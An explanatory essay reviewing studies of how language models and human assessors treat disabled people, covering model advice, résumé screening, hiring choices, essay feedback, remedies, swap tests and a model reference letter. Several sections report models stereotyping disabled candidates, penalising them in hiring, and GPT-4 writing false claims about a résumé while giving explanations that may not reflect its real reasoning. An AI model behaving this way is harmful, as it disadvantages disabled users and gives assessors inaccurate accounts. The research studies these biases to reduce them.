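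Several of the questions asked directly about difficulties or different treatment "because of" autism, which encourages the model to tell a story about autism. The comparison of 58 with 43 percent is more convincing because that question was not worded this way. Park and colleagues analyzed the interviews but not the conversations or the assignments. A character could contribute the group's best idea and still appear in the interviews as someone who needs looking after, so the results don't show whether the model also gave the autistic students weaker ideas.

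These stereotypes can also affect the advice models give to users. Wohn and colleagues collected 345,000 answers from six models to questions of the form "Should I do A or B?", with and without a statement that the user was autistic. They first checked that each question was sensitive to a stereotype, for example by telling the models that the user had poor or good social skills. When users disclosed autism, most models more often advised them to avoid social events, confrontations, new experiences and romance.

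One question, about competence, was whether to attempt a hard calculus problem at work or hand it to a coworker. Stereotypes about intelligence were not among the four that appeared in most models. The models' caution was mainly about socializing, although always skipping drinks with colleagues may also hurt an employee's career.

Wohn and colleagues interviewed 11 autistic people, some of whom found the cautious advice affirming while others found it infantilizing. Advice to stay home could suit someone who is exhausted but hold back someone who is lonely.

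### Who decides what counts as pity?

Disabled people also disagree about individual answers from models. For *DisaBench*, Kim, Tanase and Mallon (2026) wrote 175 prompts with disabled contributors and tested Llama 4 Maverick, Grok-3 and Phi-4, models from late 2024 and early 2025. Two annotators from a group of four with experience of disability judged each of the 525 answers. Where the two agreed, they found 17.5 percent of the answers harmful. Stereotyping was the most common problem. In one failure the researchers describe, a Deaf user asks about careers and gets a list of jobs that deaf people can do.

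Eleven prompts tested for "pity and glorification", a category that covers both the suffering and the inspiration narrative. Agreement was lowest in this category, at 0.09 on a scale where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect. Kim and colleagues think this reflects real disagreement among disabled people, because the same guidelines produced much better agreement on physical dangers. That is plausible, but 11 prompts and three models give only 33 answers, too few for a precise figure. The result also does not show whether pity or glorification was more common, because the category combines them.

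Kim and colleagues tried two automatic filters, which caught 1 and 2 percent of the answers that annotators had judged harmful, and none of those in the pity and glorification category. Developers who rely on such filters could remove insults from a model's answers but leave in both the suffering and inspiration narratives.

All the models in these studies were old by the end of 2026. The most recent was GPT-5, from August 2025, and Halevy and colleagues tested it on common sense, not on how it describes disabled people. Bombieri and colleagues warn that their results may change as companies update their models. The tone of models' writing about disability changed considerably between GPT-2 and GPT-4, so posts from 2024 are weak evidence about a model released in 2026. Bombieri and colleagues have published their code and data, so anyone with access to a newer model could repeat the 36 prompts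 at little cost.

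## What do language models say when they assess a disabled candidate?

When a file mentions a disability, language models often write about diversity, resilience, special talents or the help the person will need. In one experiment, GPT-4 also wrote less about the candidate's research and work experience, although these were the same as in the file without the disability. The effect on which candidates models choose seems smaller. In the largest test, models picked disabled candidates about 6 percent less often than equally qualified candidates without a disability, though some models preferred the disabled candidates.

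### GPT-4 and the better résumé

In *Identifying and Improving Disability Bias in GPT-Based Resume Screening*, Glazko, Mohammed and colleagues (2024) started with a computer science graduate student's real résumé. They made six longer versions by adding four items: a scholarship, a panel talk, membership in a student organization and selection as a finalist for a leadership award. The items in each version named a particular disability or just "disability", and made up less than 7 percent of the text. GPT-4 then ranked the original résumé against each longer version ten times for a student research job at a large software company.

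The longer résumé was stronger because it contained everything in the plain résumé plus four achievements. The table shows how often GPT-4 and a customized version that the researchers made afterward ranked the longer résumé first.

| Disability named in the four items | First with GPT-4 | First with the customized version |
|---|---|---|
| "Disability" in general | 5 of 10 | 10 of 10 |
| Blindness | 5 of 10 | 8 of 10 |
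| Cerebral palsy | 2 of 10 | 5 of 10 |
| Depression | 2 of 10 | 2 of 10 |
| Deafness | 1 of 10 | 9 of 10 |
| Autism | 0 of 10 | 3 of 10 |
| Total | 15 of 60 | 37 of 60 |

The GPT-4 results for autism and deafness are hard to attribute to chance. Those for depression and cerebral palsy are less secure, since a coin would give two or fewer wins out of ten about once in 18 attempts. GPT-4 was also inconsistent, declaring a tie in only seven of ten trials when it compared two identical résumés. Extra awards alone do not seem to explain the results, because GPT-4 did not penalize awards unrelated to disability when the researchers tested them. But all the trials used one person's résumé and one job, so they show how consistently GPT-4 treated this pair of files and little about how it would treat an accountant or a nurse.

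The explanations are more interesting than the ranking. After each ranking GPT-4 listed the pros and cons of both candidates, and Glazko and colleagues counted its words:

| Word | About the plain résumé | About the longer résumé | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| research | 664 | 493 | −26% |
| experience | 539 | 376 | −30% |
| industry | 249 | 182 | −27% |
| DEI (diversity, equity and inclusion) | 113 | 290 | +157% |

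Because both résumés listed the same research and jobs, these counts are the most direct evidence so far that assessors can write about a disability in space they would otherwise give to the work. The evidence would be stronger with a third résumé that had four extra items about something unrelated to disability, such as chess. Those items might also have crowded out some of the research, though they probably wouldn't have led GPT-4 to write about diversity.

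Some of what GPT-4 wrote was false. It described the candidate with the cerebral palsy items as doing research on "AI for cerebral palsy", which would be too narrow for the job. It wrote that the autism version showed less leadership, although that version had an additional leadership award.

Glazko and colleagues argue that people stereotype disabled people as suffering or inspirational, and that both stereotypes can overshadow a person's professional qualifications. This is nearly identical to the displacement claim, but their data only partly support it. GPT-4 several times described the candidate whose résumé included depression-related items as focused on "personal challenges", and wrote that this might detract from the technical side of the role. The résumé mentioned no such challenges, so this looks like a trace of the suffering stereotype, though it appeared for only one of the six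 résumé versions. The paper gives no example of GPT-4 calling the candidate inspiring. The closest is "commendable", which GPT-4 used 30 times about the longer résumés, usually just before a criticism, and never about the plain one.

GPT-4 mostly described the disabled candidate as an advocate, rather than as pitiable or heroic. It mistook a scholarship or a club membership for diversity work, then inferred that someone so busy with diversity must have done less research. It gave the candidate's work a worse assessment even though the work had not changed.

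GPT-4's explanations may not reflect how it reached its ranking. The researchers asked for the pros and cons afterward, and a model can produce plausible reasons for a choice that had other causes.

### Telling the model to be less ableist

Glazko and colleagues customized GPT-4 by telling it in ordinary language to avoid ableism, follow principles of disability justice and support diversity, which required no programming or new training data. The customized version ranked the longer résumé first in 37 trials, up from 15.

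The improvement was statistically clear only for deafness and for disability in general. The depression version did not improve at all, and the autism version still lost seven times out of ten. The researchers rightly ask readers not to mention the success without these failures, because an employer who looked only at the total would think the problem mostly solved.

Another reason for caution is that the instructions included "advocating for equitable and inclusive hiring practices", which a model might follow by favoring disabled candidates whatever their record. This experiment could not have detected that, because the résumé with the disability items was always the better one. Testing for it would require a candidate with the same four items and a weaker research record.

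### 2,820 conversations between invented managers

Phutane, Jung and colleagues (2025), in *ABLEIST*, collected far more text, a total of 2,820 conversations. They told six models (Claude 3.7 Sonnet, GPT-4.1, Gemini 2.5, DeepSeek-V3, Llama 3.1 8B and OLMo 2 7B) to act as a recruiting tool and to present their reasoning about an applicant as a dialogue between two hiring managers. The applicant was 35 and had five years of experience as either a school teacher or a software developer. Most of the 47 profiles described someone who was blind, was autistic or had cerebral palsy, and many added a gender, a nationality or an Indian caste. Each model wrote five conversations for each combination of profile and job.

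The researchers drew up eight labels for kinds of ableism, with advice from four experts with disabilities. They labeled 165 conversations by hand and had GPT-5 label the rest. At least one label applied to 99.7 percent of the conversations about disabled candidates, compared with 43.3 percent of the baseline conversations, in which the candidate's profile listed the disability as "none".

The table gives the share of conversations with each label. These shares are calculated from the increases over the baseline that the paper reports for profiles that mentioned only a disability. They are approximate because the paper's averages over all profiles differ somewhat.

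| Label | What it covers | No disability | Disability |
|---|---|---|---|
| One-size-fits-all ableism | Treating everyone with the disability as alike | 37% | 91% |
| Infantilization | Doubting competence or independence | 23% | 91% |
| Ability saviorism | Offering help that nobody asked for | 33% | 86% |
| Technoableism | Treating technology as a way to overcome the disability | 27% | 83% |
| Superhumanization | Crediting the person with extraordinary gifts | 10% | 82% |
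| Anticipated ableism | Worrying how parents, clients or others will react | 2% | 68% |
| Tokenism | Valuing the person mainly for diversity | 0% | 58% |
| Inspiration porn | Admiring the person for their identity | 0% | 45% |

The inspiration narrative appears almost in its textbook form in Gemini's comment on a blind teacher's effect on students: "It could be incredibly inspiring." Gemini also wrote that an autistic developer might be "someone who writes bug-free code". Llama's output expressed doubt about a blind teacher's competence with the question "how will she manage a classroom".

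Doubts about the candidate's competence appeared in 91 percent of the conversations and descriptions of extraordinary gifts in 82 percent, so at least 73 percent contained both. This mix of doubt and praise resembles the human stereotype of wheelchair users as courageous but not very competent, although here one invented manager may have expressed the doubt and the other the praise.

Across all profiles, Claude questioned the candidate's competence in 34 percent of its conversations and DeepSeek in 88 percent. Claude also credited candidates with superhuman gifts most often, in 76 percent of conversations. Llama did so least often, in 51 percent, and questioned competence in 85 percent. With six models, this link between fewer doubts and more superhuman gifts may be a coincidence. But training a model only to stop expressing doubts might well lead to more compliments about hyperfocus instead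 of more discussion of the candidate's code.

### Teachers, autistic developers and Dalit women

Inspiration was much more common for teachers than for developers, by far the largest difference between the two jobs. Phutane and colleagues suggest that jobs in the public eye carry stronger social expectations. A simpler explanation is that teachers have an audience of children, whom a model can easily describe as inspired. In either case, the supposed benefit to the pupils is not evidence that the candidate can teach fractions.

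Autistic candidates received more superhuman praise than the others, mostly for focus, logic and pattern recognition. Some autistic people have these strengths, but the candidate's profile did not mention them. Assessments of blind candidates mentioned technology the most, especially screen readers.

Tokenism rose when a disabled candidate also belonged to a group with less power. It was 24 percent more common (in relative terms) for women and transgender people, 42 percent more common for Dalits, whom the caste system traditionally confined to stigmatized work, and 51 percent more common for people in both groups. Inspiration hardly changed with gender or caste alone but rose by 51 percent with both. GPT-4.1 wrote of disabled Dalit candidates that "resilience translates into persistence and problem-solving skills", though the input didn't describe them as resilient. It inferred hardship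 from two words in the profile and presented it as a job skill.

Longer profiles alone do not explain these increases, because specifying that a candidate was a man or a high-caste Brahmin raised the scores by only about 6 percent. However, the labels for inspiration, tokenism and superhuman gifts cover praise for any marginalized identity, so a remark about how much a school would benefit from a Dalit teacher counts even if it has nothing to do with her blindness.

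### How much did the prompt invite?

The only professional information in the profiles was one line about five years of experience. The rest described who the candidate was, yet the prompt required an "elaborate back-and-forth discussion". If the application from Ines Duarte, the invented bridge engineer, gave only her age, her wheelchair use and the words "five years of engineering experience", a human panel would talk about the wheelchair too. The audit can therefore show which ideas about disability these models readily produce, but not that those ideas displace an assessment of the work, because the models had no work to assess.

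The dialogue format also matters. Two managers who agree at once have little to discuss, so a model is likely to make one of them raise a difficulty. The labeling rules counted a harm as present even when the other manager rejected it. If one manager says that a blind man could not supervise children and the other replies that blind teachers do so every day, the conversation is labeled infantilizing, though a reader might reasonably think it handled a bad argument well.

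Some labels also cover remarks that can be useful. One of the paper's examples of technoableism is "with the right tools, they can be just as productive as anyone else." Phutane and colleagues object that putting equipment ahead of skills and experience makes blind candidates seem qualified only if technology compensates for their disability. That complaint about emphasis is fair, but an employer who never asks which screen reader works with the company's software will not be ready on the candidate's first day. The label for unrequested help has a similar weakness, because a candidate who exists only as a few lines of text cannot ask for help.

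The baseline consists of only one profile and 60 conversations. Even there, a disability line reading "none" led some models to remark that the company would save on accommodations. Merely including the line seems to prompt models to bring up disability.

The most quoted figure, that disabled candidates met up to 58 times as much harm, is worth checking. It comes from a reported rise in tokenism of 5,833 percent. With 60 baseline conversations, a single case would be 1.7 percent, and a rise of that size would bring the rate to 99 percent:

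1.67% × (1 + 58.33) = 99%

But tokenism then rose by another 51 percent for candidates marginalized by both gender and caste, which would be impossible if it already stood at 99 percent. The figures make sense only if the baseline had no cases and the researchers, or their software, used 1 percent in place of zero. Tokenism therefore went from none of 60 conversations to about 58 percent. That difference is large and convincing, but the "58 times" comes from dividing by the substituted 1 percent. The reported 45-fold rise in inspiration arose the same way.

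The audit did not measure the suffering narrative, because none of its eight labels covers pity or a miserable life. The prompt also asked each model to end with the candidate's probability of success, but the paper reports no results for these probabilities. A model may have praised, doubted and patronized a disabled candidate and still given her as high a probability of success as any other candidate.

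### Can software catch it?

Phutane and colleagues ran the conversations through four common moderation tools, including Google's Perspective and OpenAI's moderation service. None scored any conversation high enough to flag it. Such tools mainly detect insults, threats and hatred, which are absent when a manager calls a blind teacher an inspiration.

The researchers therefore trained a small model, based on Llama 3.1, to assign their eight labels. They tested it on 60 human-labeled conversations it had not seen and report scores between 0.71 and 0.91. A score of 1 would mean no missed cases and no false alarms. For inspiration, the published rates imply that the model found 14 of 16 cases and raised four false alarms. For technoableism, it found 29 of 30 cases but also flagged 22 of the 30 conversations that did not contain it. An employer could use the model to find passages worth rereading,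 but the number of flags would be a poor measure of how ableist a set of references was.

People needed practice at the task too. When three of the researchers first labeled the same 20 conversations independently, their agreement was only 0.37 out of 1. After two rounds of discussion, it rose to 0.71.

An earlier study, *Cold, Calculated, and Condescending* (Phutane, Seelam and Vashistha, 2024), helps explain why the usual tools fail. In the study, 130 disabled and 60 nondisabled people rated 200 social media comments, 175 of them ableist. Disabled raters gave the ableist comments an average toxicity of 7.07 out of 10, while three automatic filters gave them 2.46. About two-thirds of the ableist comments were implicit, such as telling someone how brave they are for living with a disability.

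GPT-4, Gemini, Claude and Llama rated the same comments and explained their ratings. Several of them rated harmless comments as more ableist than disabled people did. Another 40 disabled people reviewed the explanations. They appreciated that the models recognized common slights, but found the explanations generic, clinical and judgmental, and wanted ones that would teach a reader why the remark hurts. A model asked to check a reference for ableism may therefore criticize a harmless sentence in a judgmental tone.

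### Whom do models choose?

A model's decisions can differ from its words, as a person's can, and two studies measured models' decisions. Kamruzzaman and Kim (2025), in *The Impact of Disability Disclosure on Fairness and Bias*, gave five small models three candidates with the same name, gender, race and qualifications. The candidates differed only in whether they answered "yes", "no" or "I do not want to answer" to the disability question that many American application forms include. Across 16 occupations, all five models most often chose the candidate who answered "no".

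When Kamruzzaman and Kim asked the models for reasons, the models tended to assume that disabled people need accommodations or cannot adapt. Mistral, for instance, wrote that a candidate without a disability had built a career "without needing accommodations" and was probably more self-assured. The reasons they quote do not mention courage or tragedy. They are closer to an employer's worries, although GPT-4 never mentioned the cost of hiring in the résumé study.

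The design exaggerates the practical importance of the preference. The candidates were identical and the model had to pick one, so even a slight preference could decide every case. The same preference might make no difference when one candidate is clearly better qualified.

In *AI Alignment Amplifies the Role of Race, Gender, and Disability in Hiring*, Wang, Shen and Thaler (2026) avoided this by comparing candidates with different qualifications. They generated résumés for 177 occupations from American labor statistics and inserted a block stating each candidate's gender and race and whether they reported a disability. Each of 29 models made 70,800 choices between two candidates. Because the researchers knew every candidate's education, experience and skills, they could estimate how much each fact affected the models' choices.

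Twenty of the models had gone through the second stage of training, the one based on people's preferences. On average these models favored women by 13 percent and Black candidates by 8 percent, and penalized disabled candidates by 6 percent. The disability effect varied in direction from model to model, while every one of the 20 favored women. In the study's equation, the odds of choosing a disabled candidate over an equally qualified one without a disability are:

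e^(−0.066) = 0.94

Out of 100 such pairs, the disabled candidate would win about 48 and the other candidate about 52. Wang and colleagues compare this with employers, who in past field experiments gave disabled applicants 41 percent fewer positive responses. The two numbers measure different things, so the comparison may make the models look less biased than they are. An employer can ignore almost every applicant, so a slight doubt about disabled applicants leads to a large gap in replies. The models had to choose one of two candidates, and their gap would probably grow if they had to pick five out of a hundred.

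### What the second stage of training changed

Ten of the comparisons were between a model that had gone through both stages and a version that had gone through only the first. The studies of invented social media posts lacked this comparison. Wang and colleagues report that the second stage increased the disability penalty by 152 percent. The absolute change was small, as their figures imply that the disabled candidate's wins fell from about 49 to about 48 of 100 evenly matched pairs.

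Before the second stage, the models hardly responded to qualifications and chose almost at random. Afterward, they gave each qualification 3.4 to 4.5 times as much weight, while the disability penalty was 2.5 times as large. Disability therefore mattered more in absolute terms but less relative to qualifications. The effects of gender and race grew about fivefold, more than the weight of any qualification.

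The models also gave disabled candidates more credit than others for the same general skills, and penalized them more when the résumé listed no work experience and so gave no evidence of those skills. Low expectations could explain both results, since good evidence is more surprising when the assessor expects little, and missing evidence leaves the low expectation in place. If that is right, a detailed record should help disabled candidates with these models, whereas a longer record did not protect the disabled accountants who applied to American employers.

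Wang and colleagues looked for a possible cause in the safety examples used to train Olmo 3, a model whose training data are public. Examples that argue for a group's equal standing were 34 percent rarer for disability than for gender and 40 percent rarer than for race. This fits the results, but nobody has tested whether training a model on more of these examples about disability removes the penalty.

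The models answered only "1" or "2", so the study does not show whether they would have described the disabled candidates as brave, unfortunate or expensive. The newest models it tested, such as GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, date from 2025, and developers have since released several generations of newer models.

### Kinder comments on the same essay

Outside hiring, the closest thing to a performance review is a test of feedback on schoolwork in *Marked Pedagogies* (Tan, Phalen and Demszky, 2026). *Marked Pedagogies* had four models (GPT-4o, GPT-3.5 and two versions of Llama 3) comment on 600 persuasive essays by eighth-grade students as an English teacher would. It then repeated the request with one added sentence saying that the student had a learning disability designation. This is a swap test, in which the assessor sees the same work twice and only the mention of a disability changes.

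With the added sentence, the models used words such as "great", "try", "let's", "easier" and "simpler" more often, and words such as "argument", "reasoning", "analysis", "specific" and "vague" less often. One typical comment praised a "great start" and advised splitting a sentence into shorter ones. Without the added sentence, a typical comment called a word vague, proposed two better ones and asked the student to develop the idea.

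The norm to be kind would lead a teacher to respond this way too, but here the criticism also moved from the argument to the length of the sentences. A student who gets such comments may write tidier essays without learning that their reasoning is weak.

Tan and colleagues also measured the shift and found that the 20 words most typical of the learning disability feedback made up 3.3 percent of the relevant words without the label and 6.6 percent with it. Because the researchers had chosen those words for being more common in that feedback, the doubling is weaker evidence than the lists of words.

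Some of the change may have been appropriate, since the instruction was to give feedback that would "best address the student's needs", and some students with dyslexia want help with long sentences. But the label covers many different difficulties, and the essay was better evidence of what this student needed. Feedback to students described in the prompt as unmotivated also had a gentle tone, with plenty of "great" and "let's".

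The models wrote comments but gave no grades, so it is unknown whether they would also have graded the essay higher or lower. Researchers do not seem to have run the same swap on job references or annual reviews. This would be easy to do with Ines's calculations, and the planted errors would show whether a model had failed to detect a mistake or had detected it but politely left it out.

In *AccessEval*, Panda, Agarwal and Patel (2025) asked 21 models pairs of questions about six areas of everyday life. One question in each pair mentioned one of nine types of disability, and the other mentioned none. The answers to questions that mentioned a disability were less accurate, as well as more negative and more stereotyped, especially for disabilities of hearing, speech and movement. The models were answering users' questions, not assessing candidates. If the same happened when a model wrote a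 reference for a disabled employee, the reference could include wrong dates and omit projects, in addition to complimenting her courage.

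## What keeps an assessment on the person's work?

Assessors are more likely to judge disabled people by their work if they decide beforehand what the job requires, ask every candidate the same questions and look at a sample of the work. But most of the evidence for these remedies comes from research on gender and race. Few studies have tested them on disability, and in one of those the fairer procedure made assessors less favorable to disabled candidates.

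### Criteria and structured interviews

An employer who has not decided what a job requires can adjust the requirements to suit the candidate he already prefers. Uhlmann and Cohen reported in 2005 that people choosing a police chief did this in favor of men, and that they stopped when they had to commit to their criteria first. That evidence is now weaker, because male assessors favored the women when researchers repeated the main design with more participants. Commitment did work in an experiment by Ebersole, in which people judged a scientific study about child care. Those who had first committed to standards for a good study no longer rejected its methods when its results contradicted their beliefs. Neither experiment involved a disabled candidate.

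*How to improve gender equality in the workplace* (2025), the Office for Equality and Opportunity's guide for British employers, rates clear, behavior-based requirements as "promising", its label for actions that need more research. It recommends "you keep confidential information to yourself" over "you are reliable". The same change would help in Ines Duarte's case. If "finds errors in load calculations" replaced "resilient", an assessor would have something to check and less reason to tell a story about her wheelchair.

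Setting the criteria early doesn't help if they are the wrong ones. Guide Dogs' *Breaking Barriers* (2026), an Australian report, lists unnecessary criteria and inaccessible language in job advertisements among the things that exclude disabled candidates. A firm that requires a driver's license for a desk job will turn away blind applicants even if it applies its criteria consistently.

In a structured interview, every candidate gets the same questions in the same order, and the interviewers grade the answers against criteria they wrote beforehand. The Office for Equality and Opportunity rates structured interviews "effective", its top category, because studies of them find no difference in scores by gender or ethnicity.

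Researchers have also tested structured interviews with disabled candidates. In *The structured interview* (2006), raters in unstructured interviews rated disabled candidates higher than equally qualified nondisabled ones, and structure reduced this leniency. That makes ratings more accurate but doesn't necessarily help disabled applicants. Many employers ignore their applications, so an employer who structures only the interview may remove the leniency there without changing the harsher treatment at the application stage. The leniency may also have helped applicants little, since favorable ratings in experiments often don't lead to job offers.

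### Work samples and anonymous applications

A work sample is a task that resembles the job, such as checking a set of bridge calculations. The Office for Equality and Opportunity considers such tasks promising for women if employers write the scoring rules first and test more than one skill. Colella and Varma's videotape experiment, the nearest evidence on disability, suggests that a work sample may produce a fair score that the employer then discounts. The task itself can also be a barrier, for example if its drawings don't work with a screen reader.

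Anonymous applications, by contrast, remove the information that could bias an assessor. IZA World of Labor's *Anonymous job applications and hiring discrimination* reviews field experiments on gender or ethnic background in France, Germany, the Netherlands and Sweden. In most, minority candidates got as many callbacks as comparable majority candidates when applications were anonymous. The extra interviews led to more job offers for minority candidates generally in one of the two Swedish experiments, but only for women in the other.

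In the French experiment, which involved about 1,000 firms, anonymizing applications reduced callbacks for migrants and people from deprived neighborhoods. One explanation is that employers had previously made allowances for a difficult background and could no longer do so. Anonymity can also block deliberate efforts to hire more people from a minority. In *Going blind to see more clearly*, more than 2,100 Australian public servants shortlisted candidates for an imaginary senior job, some with and some without details of gender and ethnicity. Those who had the details tended to favor women and minority candidates, so hiding the details would have removed that advantage.

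Nobody in these trials hid a disability. Hiding one has some promise, because in Bendick's American audit most of the disadvantage arose before anyone had met the applicant. But a two-year gap in a résumé looks worse if the employer can't learn that the applicant spent it in a spinal unit. Listing experience as "4 years" instead of "2016 to 2020" may partly solve this. It raised callbacks by 15 percent for British women returning to work after caring for children.

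### Criticism that comes with a high standard

Once someone has the job, the assessor has to be able to say that a piece of work is bad. In *The Mentor's Dilemma* (1999), the psychologists Cohen, Steele and Ross studied how Black and White American students responded to critical comments on something they had written. Black students who got the criticism alone suspected the reviewer of more bias, and were less motivated, than White students. The difference disappeared when the reviewer added that the criticism reflected a high standard and that he believed the student could meet it. General praise worked less well, and so did mentioning the standard without the assurance.

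For Ines, such a comment might read, "The loads on the north abutment are wrong in two places. A senior engineer has to get these right before the checker sees them, and your last three drafts make me think you can." A manager following the norm to be kind would have left out the first sentence.

This remedy is borrowed from work with Black students, who had reason to wonder whether a White reviewer was prejudiced. A disabled employee may wonder the same about her manager, but she may also have heard "I know you can do it" from strangers. The assurance has to be true, and it is probably safer when it refers to her earlier work, as the sentence about the three drafts does.

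### How applicants mention a disability

Applicants can influence an assessment themselves, and here the experiments do concern disability. In *Acknowledging One's Physical Disability in the Interview* (Hebl and Skorinko, 2005), four actors each sat in a wheelchair and answered 15 ordinary interview questions. The researchers edited in a short passage about the car accident that had supposedly disabled the applicant at one of three points in the video, or left it out. Each of 137 people, mostly students, watched one video and rated the applicant from 1 to 7.

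| When the applicant mentioned the disability | Suitability for hiring | Capability |
|---|---|---|
| After about 30 seconds | 5.47 | 5.54 |
| After about 3 minutes | 5.60 | 5.44 |
| At the end | 4.98 | 5.19 |
| Never | 5.19 | 5.22 |

Timing significantly affected the hiring score but not the capability score. The hiring score included how much viewers liked the applicant, and applicants who mentioned their disability early seem to have scored higher because viewers thought they were well adjusted. An early mention may therefore weaken the suffering narrative without making the applicant seem much more capable. Mentioning the disability at the very start was not clearly better than not mentioning it, since the difference between 5.47 and 5.19 could be due to chance.

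How people describe their disability matters too. In *To Say or Not to Say*, Lyons, Martinez and colleagues (2016) compared "claiming", which presents a disability as a strength, with "downplaying", which presents it as not very important. In their survey of 85 disabled employees, downplaying was much more common.

In their first experiment, 125 adults imagined meeting a new project partner who used a wheelchair. They rated his competence 0.45 points higher on a seven-point scale when he said that "living with a disability has made me stronger" than when he didn't mention his disability. Downplaying his disability had no such effect. His statement is close to an inspiration story about himself, and it raised his competence rating even though it contained no information about his work.

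The 0.45-point gain in competence was worth only about 0.10 points on the participants' general evaluation of him as a coworker, though, because each extra point of competence went with 0.22 points on that evaluation. The groups also may not have been comparable. Lyons and colleagues excluded 43 people, many for failing attention checks, and 65 of the remaining 125 were in the group whose partner said nothing, which suggests the exclusions fell unevenly.

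In the second experiment, 179 students watched a job interview with a man in a wheelchair. Claiming his disability raised his judged competence by 0.32 points when he applied for a sales job and lowered it by 0.34 points when he applied for a job assembling machines. Lyons and colleagues suspect that students who rated him for the assembly job had not thought the wheelchair relevant until he brought it up, and then took his remark as overcompensation.

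Two further experiments, which Lyons and other coauthors summarize for the LSE Business Review, directly measured hiring managers' pity for an applicant with a hearing impairment. If the impairment was not his fault, claiming the disability and distancing himself from it both reduced the managers' pity and made them more willing to hire him. If loud music had caused it, distancing increased their pity and made them less willing. These results are unusually direct support for the activists' view that pity and employment don't go together, although the managers only stated their hiring intentions.

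Disabled job candidates may be better off talking about their technical skills. In *Disability and influence in job interviews* (2020), participants watched candidates, some of them in wheelchairs, answer an opening question. According to Rutgers' *For job seekers with disabilities, soft skills don't impress in early interviews*, disabled candidates made a better first impression with technical skills than with soft skills such as leading others, while nondisabled candidates did well with either.

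All this advice puts the burden on the applicant. The employed disabled people who shared their experience in *Getting hired* concluded that they had to work harder than others to get a job. In the LSE post, Lyons and his coauthors argue that managing bias is the employer's responsibility. They recommend that employers use structured evaluations and require managers to justify their ratings.

### How to run a swap test

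An employer can check whether any of these remedies is working by running a swap test, as Tan and colleagues did with language models and school essays. Uchida (2025), in *What hiding applicant names reveals about discrimination in evaluations*, used a similar design for academic papers. She randomly assigned 245 reviewers to see authors' names or not, and sent each of 657 papers to two reviewers who saw the names and two who didn't. Because both groups judged the same papers, differences in quality could not explain a gap between their judgments. Hiding the names helped early-career researchers and those from less prestigious institutions.

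A swap test of engineers' calculations could go like this:

1. Collect about 40 sets of calculations with planted errors, each with a short note about the engineer. Write three versions of every note. One adds that the engineer uses a wheelchair, one adds that the engineer plays chess, and one adds nothing. The chess version shows whether any personal detail would have the same effect.
2. Write the criteria and instructions, and give all assessors the same ones.
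3. Assign the versions at random. A human assessor should never see two versions of one file, because anyone who notices the swap will guess its purpose. A language model should get each version in a new conversation, so that earlier answers can't influence later ones.
4. Repeat. Several people should assess each version, and a model should assess each version perhaps 25 times, because its answers vary.
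5. Compare the scores and the number of planted errors that the assessors found.
6. Delete every mention of wheelchairs and chess from the comments. Then have people who don't know which version each comment came from sort the reasons into skill, character, need for help and so on.
7. Count the words about skills, both as a number and as a share of the whole comment.

The last step needs both figures, as these invented comments show:

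| Comment | All words | Words about skills | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| No mention of disability | 200 | 160 | 80% |
| Wheelchair, longer comment | 260 | 160 | 62% |
| Wheelchair, same length | 200 | 100 | 50% |

The share of the comment that is about the work falls in both comments that mention the wheelchair, but the assessor wrote less about the work only in the last one. In the longer comment, the assessor added the remarks about the wheelchair to everything else.

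With a language model, it is tempting to run one file a thousand times. Using many files is far better. The uncertainty in the average effect of the mention is roughly:

√(F² / n + R² / (n × r))

Here n is the number of files and r the number of runs per version. F is how much the effect differs from file to file, and R is how much the score difference varies between runs. If F is 0.4 points and R is 0.5, a thousand runs of one file leave an uncertainty of 0.40 points. Spreading the thousand runs over 40 files, with 25 runs each, reduces it to 0.07. The study by Glazko and colleagues has the limitation of a single file because it used one student's résumé.

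Finding enough human assessors is hard. If each assessor rates one file, the test needs about 175 assessors per version to have a good chance of detecting a difference of 0.3 standard deviations. A firm with six managers would have to give each manager many files.

### What a swap test misses

A swap test shows whether mentioning the wheelchair changed the assessment, but an assessment can be bad without changing. If a manager skims everyone's calculations, Ines's will get the same careless comments whether or not her wheelchair is mentioned. The planted errors help detect this. If half of the assessors are too kind and half too harsh, their mistakes can also cancel out in the average, so the spread of the scores is worth checking too.

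Earlier discrimination is harder to detect. If Ines's firm kept her off difficult bridges because of her wheelchair, every version of her file will lack that experience. A criterion that excludes disabled people is also harder to detect, because it applies whether or not the note mentions a disability. A file may also reveal the disability through other details, such as a scholarship or a school for blind children, so the version meant to omit the disability still discloses it.

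The stated reasons for an assessment may also not be the real ones. A swap test with one plain sentence about a wheelchair can't separate the effect of the disability from the effect of the story told about it. That would require further versions with a pitying or admiring paragraph.

### A better reference for Ines

Ines's manager could replace his two invented letters with this one:

> Ines Duarte has worked here for six years, on nine small bridges. She designed the foundations of a 40-meter footbridge by herself. The independent checker found two small errors, which she corrected the same day. At another site the ground was softer than the survey had indicated, and she redesigned the footings within a week, for 3 percent more than the original budget. She holds the license your post requires and knows the design codes better than I do. Two junior engineers report to her, and I now send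 back far fewer of their calculations. Her reports are too long, and she has never managed more than one contractor at a time. Ines uses a wheelchair and has asked me to explain how she does site visits. She inspects from the deck or from a hired platform, which we book a week ahead. For steep banks she gives a technician a list of photographs to take. She also rewrote our standard drawings for footbridge ramps, after noticing a landing that met the code but left a wheelchair too little room to turn.

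The site visits are in the letter because Ines asked for them. If she hadn't, her manager should have left them out. The ramp drawings belong in the letter either way because they are engineering work. Her experience probably helped her notice the landing, but the improvement would be just as good if a colleague who walks had made it.

Leaving disability out can also be unfair. Suppose Ines finished only one design in 2024 because the firm had moved to an office without an elevator and took eight months to install one. If her reference gives the number of designs but doesn't mention the elevator, the firm's failure looks like hers. The manager can't settle this with a general rule about mentioning disability, but he can show Ines the draft and ask her what to include.

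A candid letter can put an applicant at a disadvantage if other applicants' referees admit no faults. Employers can reduce this risk by sending all referees the same form with specific questions. Research has found structured forms more useful than free letters, apparently because they limit referees' generosity. In one experiment, referees were more lenient toward people they liked.

A good letter also cannot correct a reader's prejudice. *Productivity Signals and Disability-Related Hiring Discrimination* (Antinyan, Burn and Jones, 2024) found that stronger evidence of ability did not reduce the hiring disadvantage British wheelchair users face.

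### Rules for journalists and for language models

The *Associated Press Stylebook* and the style guide of the National Center on Disability and Journalism, at Arizona State University, both advise writers to mention a disability only when it is relevant to the story, and to avoid phrases like "suffers from". The relevance rule works well for a news item about a bridge, but it is weaker against the inspiration narrative, because a reporter who has decided to write about the courage of an engineer who uses a wheelchair will consider the wheelchair relevant. For a reference, a better test is whether the disability is relevant to a requirement of the job.

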